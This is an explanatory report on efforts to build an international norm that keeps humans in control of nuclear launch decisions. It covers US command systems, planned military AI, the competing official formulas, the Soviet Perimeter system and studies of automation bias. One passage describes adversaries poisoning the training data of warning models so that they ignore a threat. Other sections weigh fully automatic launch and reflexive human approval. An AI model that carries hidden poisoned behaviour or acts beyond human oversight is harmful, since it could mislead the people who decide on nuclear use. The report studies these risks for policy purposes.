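# Building a norm against AI control of nuclear launch decisions before any harm

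## How a nuclear launch is decided, where AI enters, and what a norm is

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. No artificial intelligence (AI) system has ever launched one. Some governments, scientists and campaigners want to establish, before any accident, that AI must never do so. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that decisions on nuclear use should remain under human control, a phrase that governments and experts interpret differently. Meanwhile, the American military is bringing AI into the work surrounding these decisions.

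That surrounding work is called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. It consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that warn of attack, inform the decision to use nuclear weapons and carry it out. Nuclear-armed states disclose little about their NC3, and their practices differ. Outsiders know the American system best. It comprises about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). All of them support the authority of the president, who alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. In a companion paper on launch authority, the Congressional Research Service explains that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, though officers may question its legality.

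### From warning to launch

Much of the deciding happens long before a crisis. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces the planning from the top down. The president issues guidance on what the armed forces should achieve if deterrence fails. The Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn it into more specific instructions. Military planners then choose targets and match weapons to them, while lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict. The result is a set of ready-made strike options in a binder known as the black book. Planners at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, keep revising the options as targets appear and disappear.

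American satellites would detect an attack first, using infrared sensors that pick up the heat of a large missile's exhaust plume almost as soon as the missile leaves the ground. Ground stations process the signal and send it to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, STRATCOM in Nebraska and the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon. Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM then tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way.

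They also look for confirmation from a different kind of sensor. Five radar sites, in Greenland, the United Kingdom, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, can detect long-range missiles in mid-flight, roughly ten minutes after launch. The military calls this double check "dual phenomenology". Because the two sources are independent and work by different physical principles, whatever causes a false reading on an infrared sensor is unlikely to cause one on a radar as well.

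If the warning looks serious, officers convene an emergency conference over secure links and add increasingly senior people until they reach the president. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably bring the president in at once. When the president wants to discuss strikes, the call becomes a formal nuclear decision conference. A military aide who stays near the president carries the briefcase known as the football, which contains the black book. Planners cut the book down to a short list, which a later aide compared to a breakfast menu, after Jimmy Carter complained that the original was too dense for a quick decision.

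The president can pick from the list, wait, or ask for something not on it. STRATCOM calls this last option adaptive planning. According to Knight-Boyle, planners can put together a new strike with a few weapons relatively quickly, but a crisis would leave no time to design one with hundreds of weapons and new objectives. Lawyers have to review the improvised plans too.

To give the order, the president proves his identity with a code on a plastic card called the "biscuit". The command centre at the Pentagon turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time, and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. Sending it could take as little as a minute. Launch crews take a sealed card from a safe and compare its codes with those in the message. On a submarine, the launch reportedly needs four people, and the missiles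 are ready about 15 minutes after the order arrives. On land, five two-officer crews are jointly responsible for each squadron of 50 missiles, and a launch depends on the crews' votes. If an attack destroys the command centres on the ground, aircraft can take over their work, and one type can launch the land-based missiles itself.

A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and choose. This deadline applies only if the president wants to fire before the incoming warheads land. Waiting is also an option, because bombers can leave their bases early and submarines may well survive an attack. A president who did not wait would be launching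 on warning, which means acting on sensor evidence alone, possibly before radars had confirmed what the satellites detected.

Many people are involved between a satellite warning and a missile launch, but only the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The president approves a strike from a list that planners wrote, in response to a threat that warning officers judged to be real. Automating the officers' or planners' work could therefore change the decision a great deal, even if the president kept the formal authority to make it.

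### Where AI comes in

Computers have been part of this chain for decades, but most of what they do is not AI in the sense used in the current debate. In a rule-based program, an engineer writes the conditions for an alert, such as a heat source that exceeds a set brightness and moves in a certain way. Anyone with access to the code can work out afterwards why the alarm went off. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani, in a January 2026 paper for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reserve the term "AI in NC3" for systems that learn from large datasets and do not follow pre-programmed rules. Such a system derives its criteria from examples, and its builders can measure how often it is right more easily than they can explain a particular answer.

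The distinction makes a prohibition hard to draft. A rule against only machine-learned systems would still allow a simple, conventional program to launch weapons fully automatically, while a rule against all automation would cover much of the existing warning network.

The clearest official statement about the use of AI today dates from March 2026, when STRATCOM's commander described AI and machine learning as "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it analyse and interpret vast streams of data. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, includes the quotation. The quotation does not show which data streams the commander meant, or whether any model's output reaches the warning teams or the president's conference.

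Most of the other statements concern plans. General Anthony Cotton, who led STRATCOM until 2025, said in October 2024 that the command was developing AI-enabled tools to support its leaders' decisions. A month later he gave an example from the planning stage, saying that if the president asked for something new, he would rather promise options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. He also wanted help with intelligence products and tracking the status of his forces. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has taken the same position and talks of turning "data advantage" into "decision advantage", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World* (2025).

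Other officers have proposed using AI later in the process. According to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command proposed at a March 2025 symposium that AI choose the fastest and most secure path for sending an order from the president to the forces. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using it to predict when equipment will need maintenance and to spot trends in cybersecurity. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a broader programme, the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for joining up command and control across all the armed services. AI is central to the second of the strategy's three pillars, "sense", "make sense" and "act", and one of its five lines of effort is to integrate NC3.

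Outsiders can't easily tell how soon any of this will arrive. Breaking Defense reported that Cotton conceded STRATCOM had "a long way to go" in centralising its data and complained about incompatible formats.

Officials rule AI out altogether at one step in the sequence, the decision to use a nuclear weapon. "We must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us," Cotton said in the speech covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara told the 2025 symposium that a human, the president, would always decide whether to use the weapon.

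The assurances are looser for the stages before and after that decision. Neuman wanted a person in the loop because nobody can trust an AI system's output if its data are corrupt. But he also wanted AI to route messages, because a human operator handling so many signals could not tell which paths an enemy had compromised. He was therefore relying on people to catch bad data in a system that needs AI because people can no longer keep up with the data.

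### What tempts planners and what alarms critics

AI is attractive partly because it could save time, which matters if assessing a warning, briefing the president and sending an order have to fit into half an hour or less. It could also help process more data. Cotton spoke of terabytes that would otherwise "hit the floor", and better sensors will produce more. Competition is another reason to use AI. Neuman warned the symposium that the United States would lose if its military ignored AI, TWZ reported.

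An older fear is that an enemy might strike first at a country's leaders and their communications, leaving its weapons intact but nobody able to order their use. The United States has used airborne command posts to guard against this. A more drastic option is a dead hand, a system meant to ensure retaliation after the leaders have been killed or cut off. The more a government fears such a strike, the more reason it has to delegate part of the decision in advance.

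Critics first point to false alarms. The United States received false warnings of nuclear attack several times during the Cold War. No state has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so every such warning has been false. A detector for something this rare will produce mostly false alarms unless its error rate is extremely low, whether it is a machine-learning system or a radar operator.

The same history leaves developers with little data to train on. Mennesson and Harjani point out that with so little data and few benchmarks for NC3, a model may do well in simulations and still fail in real operation. They also worry about poisoning, in which an adversary tampers with the training data so that the system, for example, ignores a particular threat. The tampering might stay hidden until a crisis, and NC3 is so closed that checking for it is difficult. An operator under pressure may also treat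 a model's recommendation as more objective than a colleague's opinion and go along with it. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

The two camps agree that AI speeds up processing but draw opposite conclusions from it. Cotton says it gives leaders better information sooner. Kimball, in the speech for the Arms Control Association, replies that the higher tempo may outrun human oversight of both the war plans and the final choice. RSIS is similarly concerned that quick machine output will displace deliberation and diplomacy. Which view is right depends on whether the president gets the time saved. If software cuts the assessment of a warning from three minutes to one, the president could use the other two to think, or the staff could build a faster timetable around the software and expect an answer two minutes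 earlier. The technology doesn't determine which happens, but military organisations under threat have a strong incentive to choose the faster timetable.

Prompt launch has been debated for years. Its defenders, as the Congressional Research Service summarises them, say that a president can always wait and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. This is a fair point, but it is less reassuring when a system turns ambiguous signals into a high-confidence estimate.

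### Norms, taboos, declarations and treaties

People who want humans to keep control of the launch decision often talk of building a norm. Most scholars of international relations use the definition from *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), which describes a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. "Appropriate" implies a shared judgement that one ought to behave in a certain way, which separates a norm from a habit or a calculation of interest.

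Good behaviour alone does not prove that a norm exists. No government has let an AI system launch a nuclear weapon, but perhaps none has wanted to. Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of norms in what people say, especially in their excuses. When the United States went on using land mines in Korea in the 1990s, it explained at length why it had to. They argue that it would not have needed to explain this if a norm against mines had not been emerging.

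A taboo is a norm so strong that people treat breaking it as unthinkable. A general who considers a forbidden weapon but rejects it because using it would damage reputations is obeying a norm; under a taboo, nobody would suggest the weapon. Stigma is the disgrace attached to a weapon or practice, and therefore to whoever uses it. It is one sign of a norm, because observers can infer from the disapproval that someone has broken a rule.

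Governments can also commit to a standard publicly without binding themselves in law, by making a political declaration. In 1985, for example, Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought," as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction*. A treaty, by contrast, creates legal obligations for the states that join it, and a state that breaks it commits a legal wrong whatever anyone thinks of the rule. States may sign a treaty whose standard they privately regard as a nuisance, and a norm can spread without a treaty, as votes for women did across much of the world. A declaration may help a norm develop or be evidence that one exists, but it may also do neither.

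### How a norm grows

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages, each with its own actors and motives. During *emergence*, individuals they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments. They usually act out of conviction or sympathy, and they need an organisation to work from. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, saw the wounded at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found what became the Red Cross. Much of the work is naming and framing an issue in competition with rival ideas of what is proper. At this stage, an observer should expect campaigns, conferences, new terms and a handful of leading states, along with opponents who openly defend the old practice. Emergence can last a long time. Twenty countries had given women the vote by 1930, more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls convention opened the American campaign.

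If enough states adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point and the *cascade* begins. In the twenty years after 1930, about forty-eight more countries adopted women's suffrage, many of them with no domestic movement pressing for it. States now join because others have. They want legitimacy and a sense of belonging, and their leaders want to be well thought of. The signs of a cascade are faster adoption, public criticism of states that hold out, and holdouts that start to justify their position. States often also write the norm into international rules, which clarify what counts as a violation.

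In the final stage, *internalisation*, people stop arguing about the norm. Officials comply without thinking about it, professions teach it to their recruits, and a proposal to break it would sound bizarre. Hardly anyone now debates whether to protect medical staff in war, for example. The strongest norms are therefore hard to detect, because their main sign is a lack of debate, which also occurs when nobody has thought about the question.

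Finnemore and Sikkink offer two tentative hypotheses about where the tipping point lies. The first is that a norm rarely tips before about a third of all states have adopted it. Support for the land-mine ban had reached 60 states, roughly that share, by May 1997, and the treaty followed in December. The second is that some states count more than others because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. For land mines, these were countries that made or used them, such as France and Britain. For nuclear launches, they are the nine states that have the weapons, and a third of the world's governments could endorse the norm without any of those nine doing so.

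A norm can spread without the support of every critical state, as the mine ban did even though the United States refused to join. Margarita Petrova goes further and argues that the bans on land mines and cluster munitions gained support partly because great powers opposed them. It is doubtful how far these examples apply to nuclear launch decisions, because a single nuclear-armed state outside the norm could cause the event it is meant to prevent, whereas a mine ban with a few holdouts still spares many people.

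Many norms never reach the tipping point. The temperance movement shared many organisers with the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage, but it failed and they succeeded. Finnemore and Sikkink report one explanation, which is that norms spread best when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and the causal chain leading to the injury is short. Campaigners against land mines could show photographs of the injured, and Dunant had walked among the wounded. A nuclear launch by an AI system would harm more innocent people than any mine, but none has happened, so there are no survivors or photographs to show. This raises the question of whether a norm can form against an event that has never happened.

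## What "human control" over nuclear weapons requires

A norm against AI launching nuclear weapons must make clear what would violate it. Governments have so far offered three main formulas. The United States and China want human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. France and Britain promise human control over every critical action that informs or carries out such a decision. The UN General Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems as a whole. The formulas differ in what humans must control, and none of them defines "human control".

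### Reading the formulas

The narrowest wording comes from the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden and Xi agreed on the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording leaves out the steps before that decision, such as detecting missiles, judging whether the alarm is real and preparing the options, as well as everything after it. Software could write the list of strikes and send the order, provided that a person made the choice in between. The wording doesn't specify who makes the choice, so it could be a president or a submarine captain. It also covers only the *use* of nuclear weapons, so a system that put forces on higher alert by itself would not breach it.

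In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised "human control and involvement" for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. This commitment is usually attributed only to France and Britain. "Informing" covers the warning teams and planners, and "executing" covers the launch crews, so a single person at the end of an automated process would not satisfy the commitment.

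The word "critical" is loose. A program that filters noise out of satellite data may seem routine, but if it lets a false signal through, everyone who uses the data afterward works from the error. Each government decides for itself, in secret, which of its programs count as critical. American policy uses similar language. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a White House rule that bars agencies from using AI intended to remove the "human 'in the loop'" from critical actions. The rule covers presidential decisions to end nuclear use as well as to begin it. "Intended" is also loose, since a tool can make the human superfluous even if nobody meant it to.

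American officials have gone further in speech. Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, quotes former secretary of state Antony Blinken in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). Blinken said that AI "should not be in the loop" on how and when a nuclear weapon is used. Taken literally, his statement would rule out the analysis tools that STRATCOM's commander calls integral to the command's work.

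Resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has the widest scope. It demands human control and oversight of NC3 systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". Because of the word "including", it also covers conventional software, which a rule about machine learning alone would miss. But it requires control of systems rather than of particular actions, so it does not specify when a person must step in. Oversight can also be weak, since one officer may oversee twenty automated processes without approving any of them.

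A later, more exact paragraph of the resolution urges the nuclear-weapon states to adopt policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". This could mean that a machine may not make the decision, or, more strictly, that it may not start the process leading to one. On the stricter reading, a warning program that summoned the president by itself would conflict with such a policy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines only five of the nine nuclear-armed countries as "nuclear-weapon states", but the resolution's main demand is not limited to those five.

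### Perimeter and its crew

The Soviet system Perimeter is hard to place under any of these formulas. Blair (2014) argues that during the Cold War neither superpower could risk absorbing a nuclear attack before retaliating, because their command systems were so fragile. Perimeter, the Soviet remedy, used rockets carrying radio transmitters to deliver launch orders when ordinary communications had failed.

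Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, pieced together how this Soviet launch system worked from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, would first send a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that unlock the missiles. This switched on the station, whose equipment then monitored whether it had lost contact with the General Staff and whether nuclear weapons were exploding nearby. If both happened, the equipment composed a launch order and transmitted it through a buried antenna to sites as far as 600 miles away. Rockets there launched automatically and flew over the missile fields for half an hour, broadcasting the order. The missiles could launch without any action by their local crews. Blair wrote that a small team had to be present at the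 radio station, but only for "certain mechanical procedures".

Other accounts give the crew a larger role. Valery Yarynich, a veteran of the Soviet rocket forces, told the journalist Nicholas Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, that the high command had rejected several fully automatic designs. The people in Perimeter's bunker "can" launch, he said, stressing the word. Thompson doubted that this freedom would mean much to a soldier underground with a checklist in front of him and every sign that his country was gone. Accounts also differ on the size of the crew. One on Daily Kos (2009) describes three or four duty officers, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising Thompson's article, describes a single man. P. D. Smith, in *The Dead Hand* (2009), mentions interviews with former Soviet officials that raise the possibility of a fully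 automatic system, and others that cast doubt on whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. A RAND paper on inadvertent nuclear war treats Perimeter as an automated system that can launch without oversight from national leaders.

Podvig has the best evidence because he relies on Soviet documents. In *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), he published an internal memo from 1985. In it, the Communist Party official in charge of the arms industry complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliation system had not received enough attention. He would hardly have complained if Perimeter, which Blair says the military exercised in November 1984, were already fully automated.

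Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs a procedure involving more people. The political leaders first had to issue a "preliminary command", which made a launch physically possible but did not order one. The command also authorised a reserve command post to order a launch if the post confirmed nuclear explosions and the loss of both the leaders and the General Staff's main centre. Outsiders do not know how much discretion the post's operators had. But the documents show that the automatic mode lacked support among the leaders and that the system never ran in it, so someone would still have had to assess the situation.

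Russia's current system is less clear. Ryabikhin (2019) reports in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* that the commander of Russia's rocket forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. He also relays an unconfirmed report that AI software is at the centre of Perimeter.

Part of the dispute is about two different kinds of automation. Blair mostly described machinery that carries a launch order to the missiles, while Yarynich and Podvig discuss who gives the order. If Perimeter's crew was free to refuse, the system would comply with the US–China wording. It would be harder to reconcile with the French and British formula, because the crew's evidence came from sensors and nobody at the missile sites had to act for the missiles to launch.

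All three formulas seem as if they should forbid a fully automatic version, but a government could claim that its leader made the decision by switching the system on hours before any attack. The US–China wording does not specify when the human must decide, or that the decision must concern an attack that has actually happened. The resolution's language about systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" makes the government's claim much harder to defend.

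According to the Daily Kos account, a Soviet leader who received an unclear warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, rather than choose in "six or ten minutes" whether to fire. If that is right, the partly automated system may have made a hasty launch by a human less likely, which is a serious argument in its favour.

### Authority given in advance

The United States responded to the same danger by giving launch authority to more people. Its commanders could order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These are nearly the same conditions that Perimeter's equipment checked. Blair dates the American arrangements from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s, and in 1993 he presumed they were still in effect.

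All three formulas allow this, because a commander is a human. They require the judgement of some person, but not necessarily the person whom a constitution or a party has put in charge. The 2022 working paper comes closest to restricting this when it mentions "sovereign decisions" and promises to keep the weapons under "persistent positive control". But that promise is about accidents and unauthorised detonations, so it doesn't rule out a launch by a commander who was given permission in advance.

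Anyone who worries about a nuclear war that no political leader chose has as much reason to object to delegation as to Perimeter, though someone who worries mainly about machines will find delegation acceptable.

### Warnings, options and vehicles without crews

Militaries now want AI for tasks that come before the launch decision. For example, a model might read satellite data and label an event a probable attack. The US–China wording permits this without conditions. The French and British formula requires a person to control the labelling, because the label informs the decision. An officer has very little control if they see only the label, and much more if they can also check the sensor readings and have the time and authority to overrule the model.

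This problem has already arisen with older software. Russia's warning system moves from one threat level to the next automatically, Ryabikhin writes. Its designers had planned a visual channel through which an operator would evaluate the satellite picture, but they later dropped it, reasoning that highly qualified people had written and tested the algorithm, whereas operators had less training and were subject to emotion. The operator can still report over a separate line that a warning looks wrong and argue for blocking it, but it is doubtful whether this involvement amounts to control.

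A model that ranks strike options for a leader would have a less visible influence, since the leader may never see the options it ranked lowest or left out. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that systems that advise commanders can shape lethal decisions without executing them, and so fall outside strict definitions of an autonomous weapon. They would apply extra scrutiny to any system that depends on machine learning and contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, whether or not a human supervises it. This would cover both the warning model and the ranking model.

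Putting a nuclear weapon on an uncrewed vehicle does not by itself remove human control. An ordinary ballistic missile has no crew either, and it steers itself once it has left the silo. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) separates four functions of a weapon: mobility, navigation, targeting and the trigger. An uncrewed submarine that patrols for weeks with a nuclear weapon aboard could move and navigate by itself under any of the formulas if a person chose the target and gave the order to fire. People still control the weapon if the submarine is programmed to return home when it loses radio contact, but if it is programmed to attack, it is a small-scale dead hand system.

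The table applies the wording of each formula to these cases. Governments have not published their own answers, and several entries are open to argument.

| Case | United States–China: the decision | France–Britain: critical actions | Resolution 80/23: the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter with a crew free to refuse | Permitted | Doubtful: machines supply the evidence and relay the order | Permitted if the crew can stop it |
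| Perimeter in a fully automatic mode | Forbidden, unless switching it on counts as the decision | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Commanders with advance authority | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| AI that classifies a missile warning | Permitted | Permitted if a person controls the assessment | Permitted under human control and oversight |
| AI that ranks strike options | Permitted | Permitted if planners control the list | Permitted under human control and oversight |
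| Uncrewed vehicle that fires only on a human order | Permitted | Probably permitted | Permitted if people control its command link |
| Uncrewed vehicle that attacks when it loses contact | Forbidden, unless an earlier order counts as the decision | Forbidden | Forbidden |

### Thirty minutes, less everything else

Even if a rule requires a person to make the launch decision, time pressure may leave that person little to decide. Suppose a missile would take 30 minutes to reach the United States, and the president wants to be able to fire before it lands. The durations below are illustrative, since the real ones are secret and would vary.

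| Step | Minutes needed | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch and radar confirms it | 10 | 20 |
| Warning teams assess it, and officers convene a conference and reach the president | 4 | 16 |
| Officers brief the president on the attack and the options | 4 | 12 |
| The command centre sends the order, crews carry it out and the missiles get clear | 5 | 7 |
| Reserve for delays | 2 | 5 |

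The president has five minutes, which is enough time to ask a few questions but not to examine the sensor data or have another team repeat the analysis. If a model produced the assessment, the president in effect either accepts or rejects it. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast might arrive in 15 minutes. The same steps take 25 minutes, so officers would have to skip the radar confirmation and hurry everything else.

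If AI halved the time for assessment and briefing, the president might have nine minutes to decide, but the decision would be based on an account that fewer people had reviewed.

A country that plans to wait until it has been hit does not face this deadline. Soviet planners considered and rejected launching on warning in the late 1960s, Podvig writes. They chose to absorb an attack and then retaliate, partly because they expected enough missiles to survive and partly because their radars would have given them too little warning. In the early 1980s they began preparing to fire during an attack, but they still meant to wait until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. This is hard to reconcile with Blair's view that neither superpower could risk waiting. But Podvig's evidence is about Soviet plans, which might have failed. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has explicitly allowed a nuclear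 response to reliable data on a missile launch, though Podvig suspects the basic procedure has stayed the same.

In their 2022 paper, France, the United Kingdom and the United States also promise procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action". People who cite the paper in discussions of AI rarely quote that line. It may matter more for human control than the clause that uses the phrase "human control", because a person who can wait for better evidence does not have to trust the first assessment.

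### What people do with a machine's account

Podvig's study of the June 1980 false alarms, based on declassified documents, gives some idea of how a human in the loop behaves. On 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, the duty controller had sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. A minute after that, NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything.

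The displays kept showing numbers anyway, because a 47-cent chip was inserting the digit 2 into routine messages. Twenty-four minutes into the incident, an officer at the Pentagon escalated it to a conference for senior commanders, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. The alert ended after 33 minutes, by which time a real missile would have landed.

The officers concluded that the data were wrong and nobody fired, which can be read as a success for human control. Podvig is less reassured, because the operators gave a great deal of weight to a screen of random numbers even though they could see satellite and radar data that showed no attack. He adds that if the screen had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI system, a call to NORAD might not have settled the matter, because NORAD might not have known how the system reached its answer.

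Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how readily people defer to AI in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds, in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly or wholly obscured aircraft. They gave an answer and then, in most rounds, received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, after which they could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

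Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This probably understates how often people yielded to an adviser who contradicted them, because the count includes rounds in which the adviser agreed. People who had done badly in practice switched more often. After AI advice, those with no correct practice answers switched more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

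People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer on AI advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn read this as overconfidence among people who know a little. On this evidence, an officer who has had a short course on an AI tool might rely on it more than one who has had no course.

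The main measure is switching, which shows reliance rather than error because a switch can be right or wrong. An additional analysis of people who had done poorly in practice comes closer to measuring error, by comparing how often a switch on an algorithm's advice corrected a mistake with how often it introduced one. Among those with the least AI background, only about half of the switches were corrections, and the share rose to nearly 70 per cent as background increased.

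Participants followed the human more often than the AI when the adviser was well tested, and preferred the AI only when the adviser was still in testing. A president might defer just as readily to a confident general. If so, part of the problem is relying on any advice under time pressure, although a general can answer questions about how he knows what he claims.

How far these findings apply to a nuclear crisis is uncertain. Horowitz and Kahn justify sampling the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, not "elites working in the White House". Their results therefore apply more to a warning operator than to a head of state, and no participant believed that millions of lives depended on the answer. More recently, Simmons-Edler and colleagues listed commanders deferring to faulty AI planning advice among the dangers of military AI, but they gave this as an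 example in a survey of risks and did not measure it.

### Whether final approval is enough

At UN talks on autonomous weapons, the American delegation said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve a system's recommendations exercises little if any judgement. Firlej and Taeihagh quote the statement. Partly for this reason, American policy on conventional autonomous weapons asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and avoids the word "control". On nuclear weapons the United States has accepted "control", and its joint wording with China does not rule out an operator who approves a strike by reflex.

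Scholars and campaigners who work on conventional weapons have tried to define "meaningful" human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) start from the human's role, which should be to act as a fail-safe against unlawful attacks, make it possible to hold someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent decides about people's lives. A working paper from the Center for a New American Security (2015) sets out practical conditions, including enough information for a conscious decision, a tested weapon and trained operators.

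A president with five minutes to decide is a moral agent and could be held to account if anyone survived. But the president is a weak fail-safe, because someone who cannot examine the evidence is unlikely to find a mistake in it. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, blames a short veto window for the errors of the American Patriot air-defence system in Iraq, which shot down a British and an American aircraft and killed three airmen.

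Defenders of the narrow wording reasonably argue that rivals can agree on it. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the United States and China had never made such a statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). Neither side had to disclose anything about its warning systems or give up a tool it was building. The rule is also short enough for a general or a software contractor to remember, and it is easy to describe a violation as a machine ordering a launch. A standard of "meaningful" control over "critical" actions would leave every government to judge its own compliance, and each dispute over what counts as critical would make it easier to justify another tool.

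Broad or vague wording can also win agreement. Roff and Moyes explain in *Meaningful Human Control* that the concept's details were left open to encourage discussion and agreement. Washington, London and Paris accepted their own broader formula two years before Biden met Xi. The narrow wording is clear in typical cases, but less so when a leader switches on an automatic system in advance or a vehicle has a standing order to attack.

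Those edge cases are worth clarifying, but false warnings from AI are a bigger gap. Given where militaries are adding AI, a leader launching because software mistook something harmless for an attack is probably more likely than a machine launching by itself. That launch would not violate the US–China wording, because a human made the decision. Under the French and British formula, someone would at least have to ask who had been in control of the warning.

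## The United States–China statement of November 2024 and its successors

The United States and China took at least a year to agree on the narrow wording. Biden's officials tried for something similar in November 2023 and failed, and they say China rejected the idea in May 2024. In November 2026, Trump's treasury secretary described a wider understanding with Xi about human involvement in military decisions generally, but it appears in no written statement from Trump and Xi's talks.

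### From Woodside to Seoul

Before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that they would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads. But Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment warned in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) that the two sides "may not be there yet". He was right, as the leaders agreed to hold talks on AI but set up no formal discussions on nuclear command. Sullivan, the national security adviser, was left to keep raising the issue with China's top foreign affairs official, Wang Yi.

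Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, an article about this failure, suggests three possible reasons why China held back. The two governments had hardly talked about military AI before. The United States had already promised human control on its own in 2022, so it would have given up nothing new in return for a Chinese promise. And people tend to think less of a proposal when an adversary makes it, a bias known as reactive devaluation.

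Governments other than China were also reluctant. In February 2023 the United States proposed a political declaration on military AI that included human control of nuclear weapons, but by November American officials had removed that clause. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, said at the United Nations that many governments welcomed the clause but that the subject needed much more discussion. Her department did not want it to become "a stumbling block" for states that might otherwise join. By May 2024, 54 states had endorsed the declaration, but China had not.

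That month Paul Dean, a senior arms control official at the U.S. State Department, made the request to China in public. A journalist had asked him whether the speed of cyberattacks might change the policy that a human must be the final decision-maker. According to the State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), he answered that the United States "would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI" and had declared this together with Britain and France. He said he "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation".

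*US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control* (Torode, 2024) reported that China's defence ministry did not immediately respond. In February, China had itself urged the largest nuclear powers to negotiate a treaty not to use nuclear weapons first against one another.

Twelve days after Dean's briefing, mid-level American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks on the risks of AI. RSIS's commentary *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) said that neither side expected tangible results. It proposed human control over nuclear weapons as a subject for later rounds.

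The United States and China seem to have discussed the issue already in Geneva. When asked about Geneva at a conference in the United States in June, Tarun Chhabra, the technology director at the National Security Council, said that autonomous systems should not get "near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon" and that every country should sign up to this. He said China did not agree, according to The Washington Times (2024), which reported that Chinese officials had rejected such limits in Geneva.

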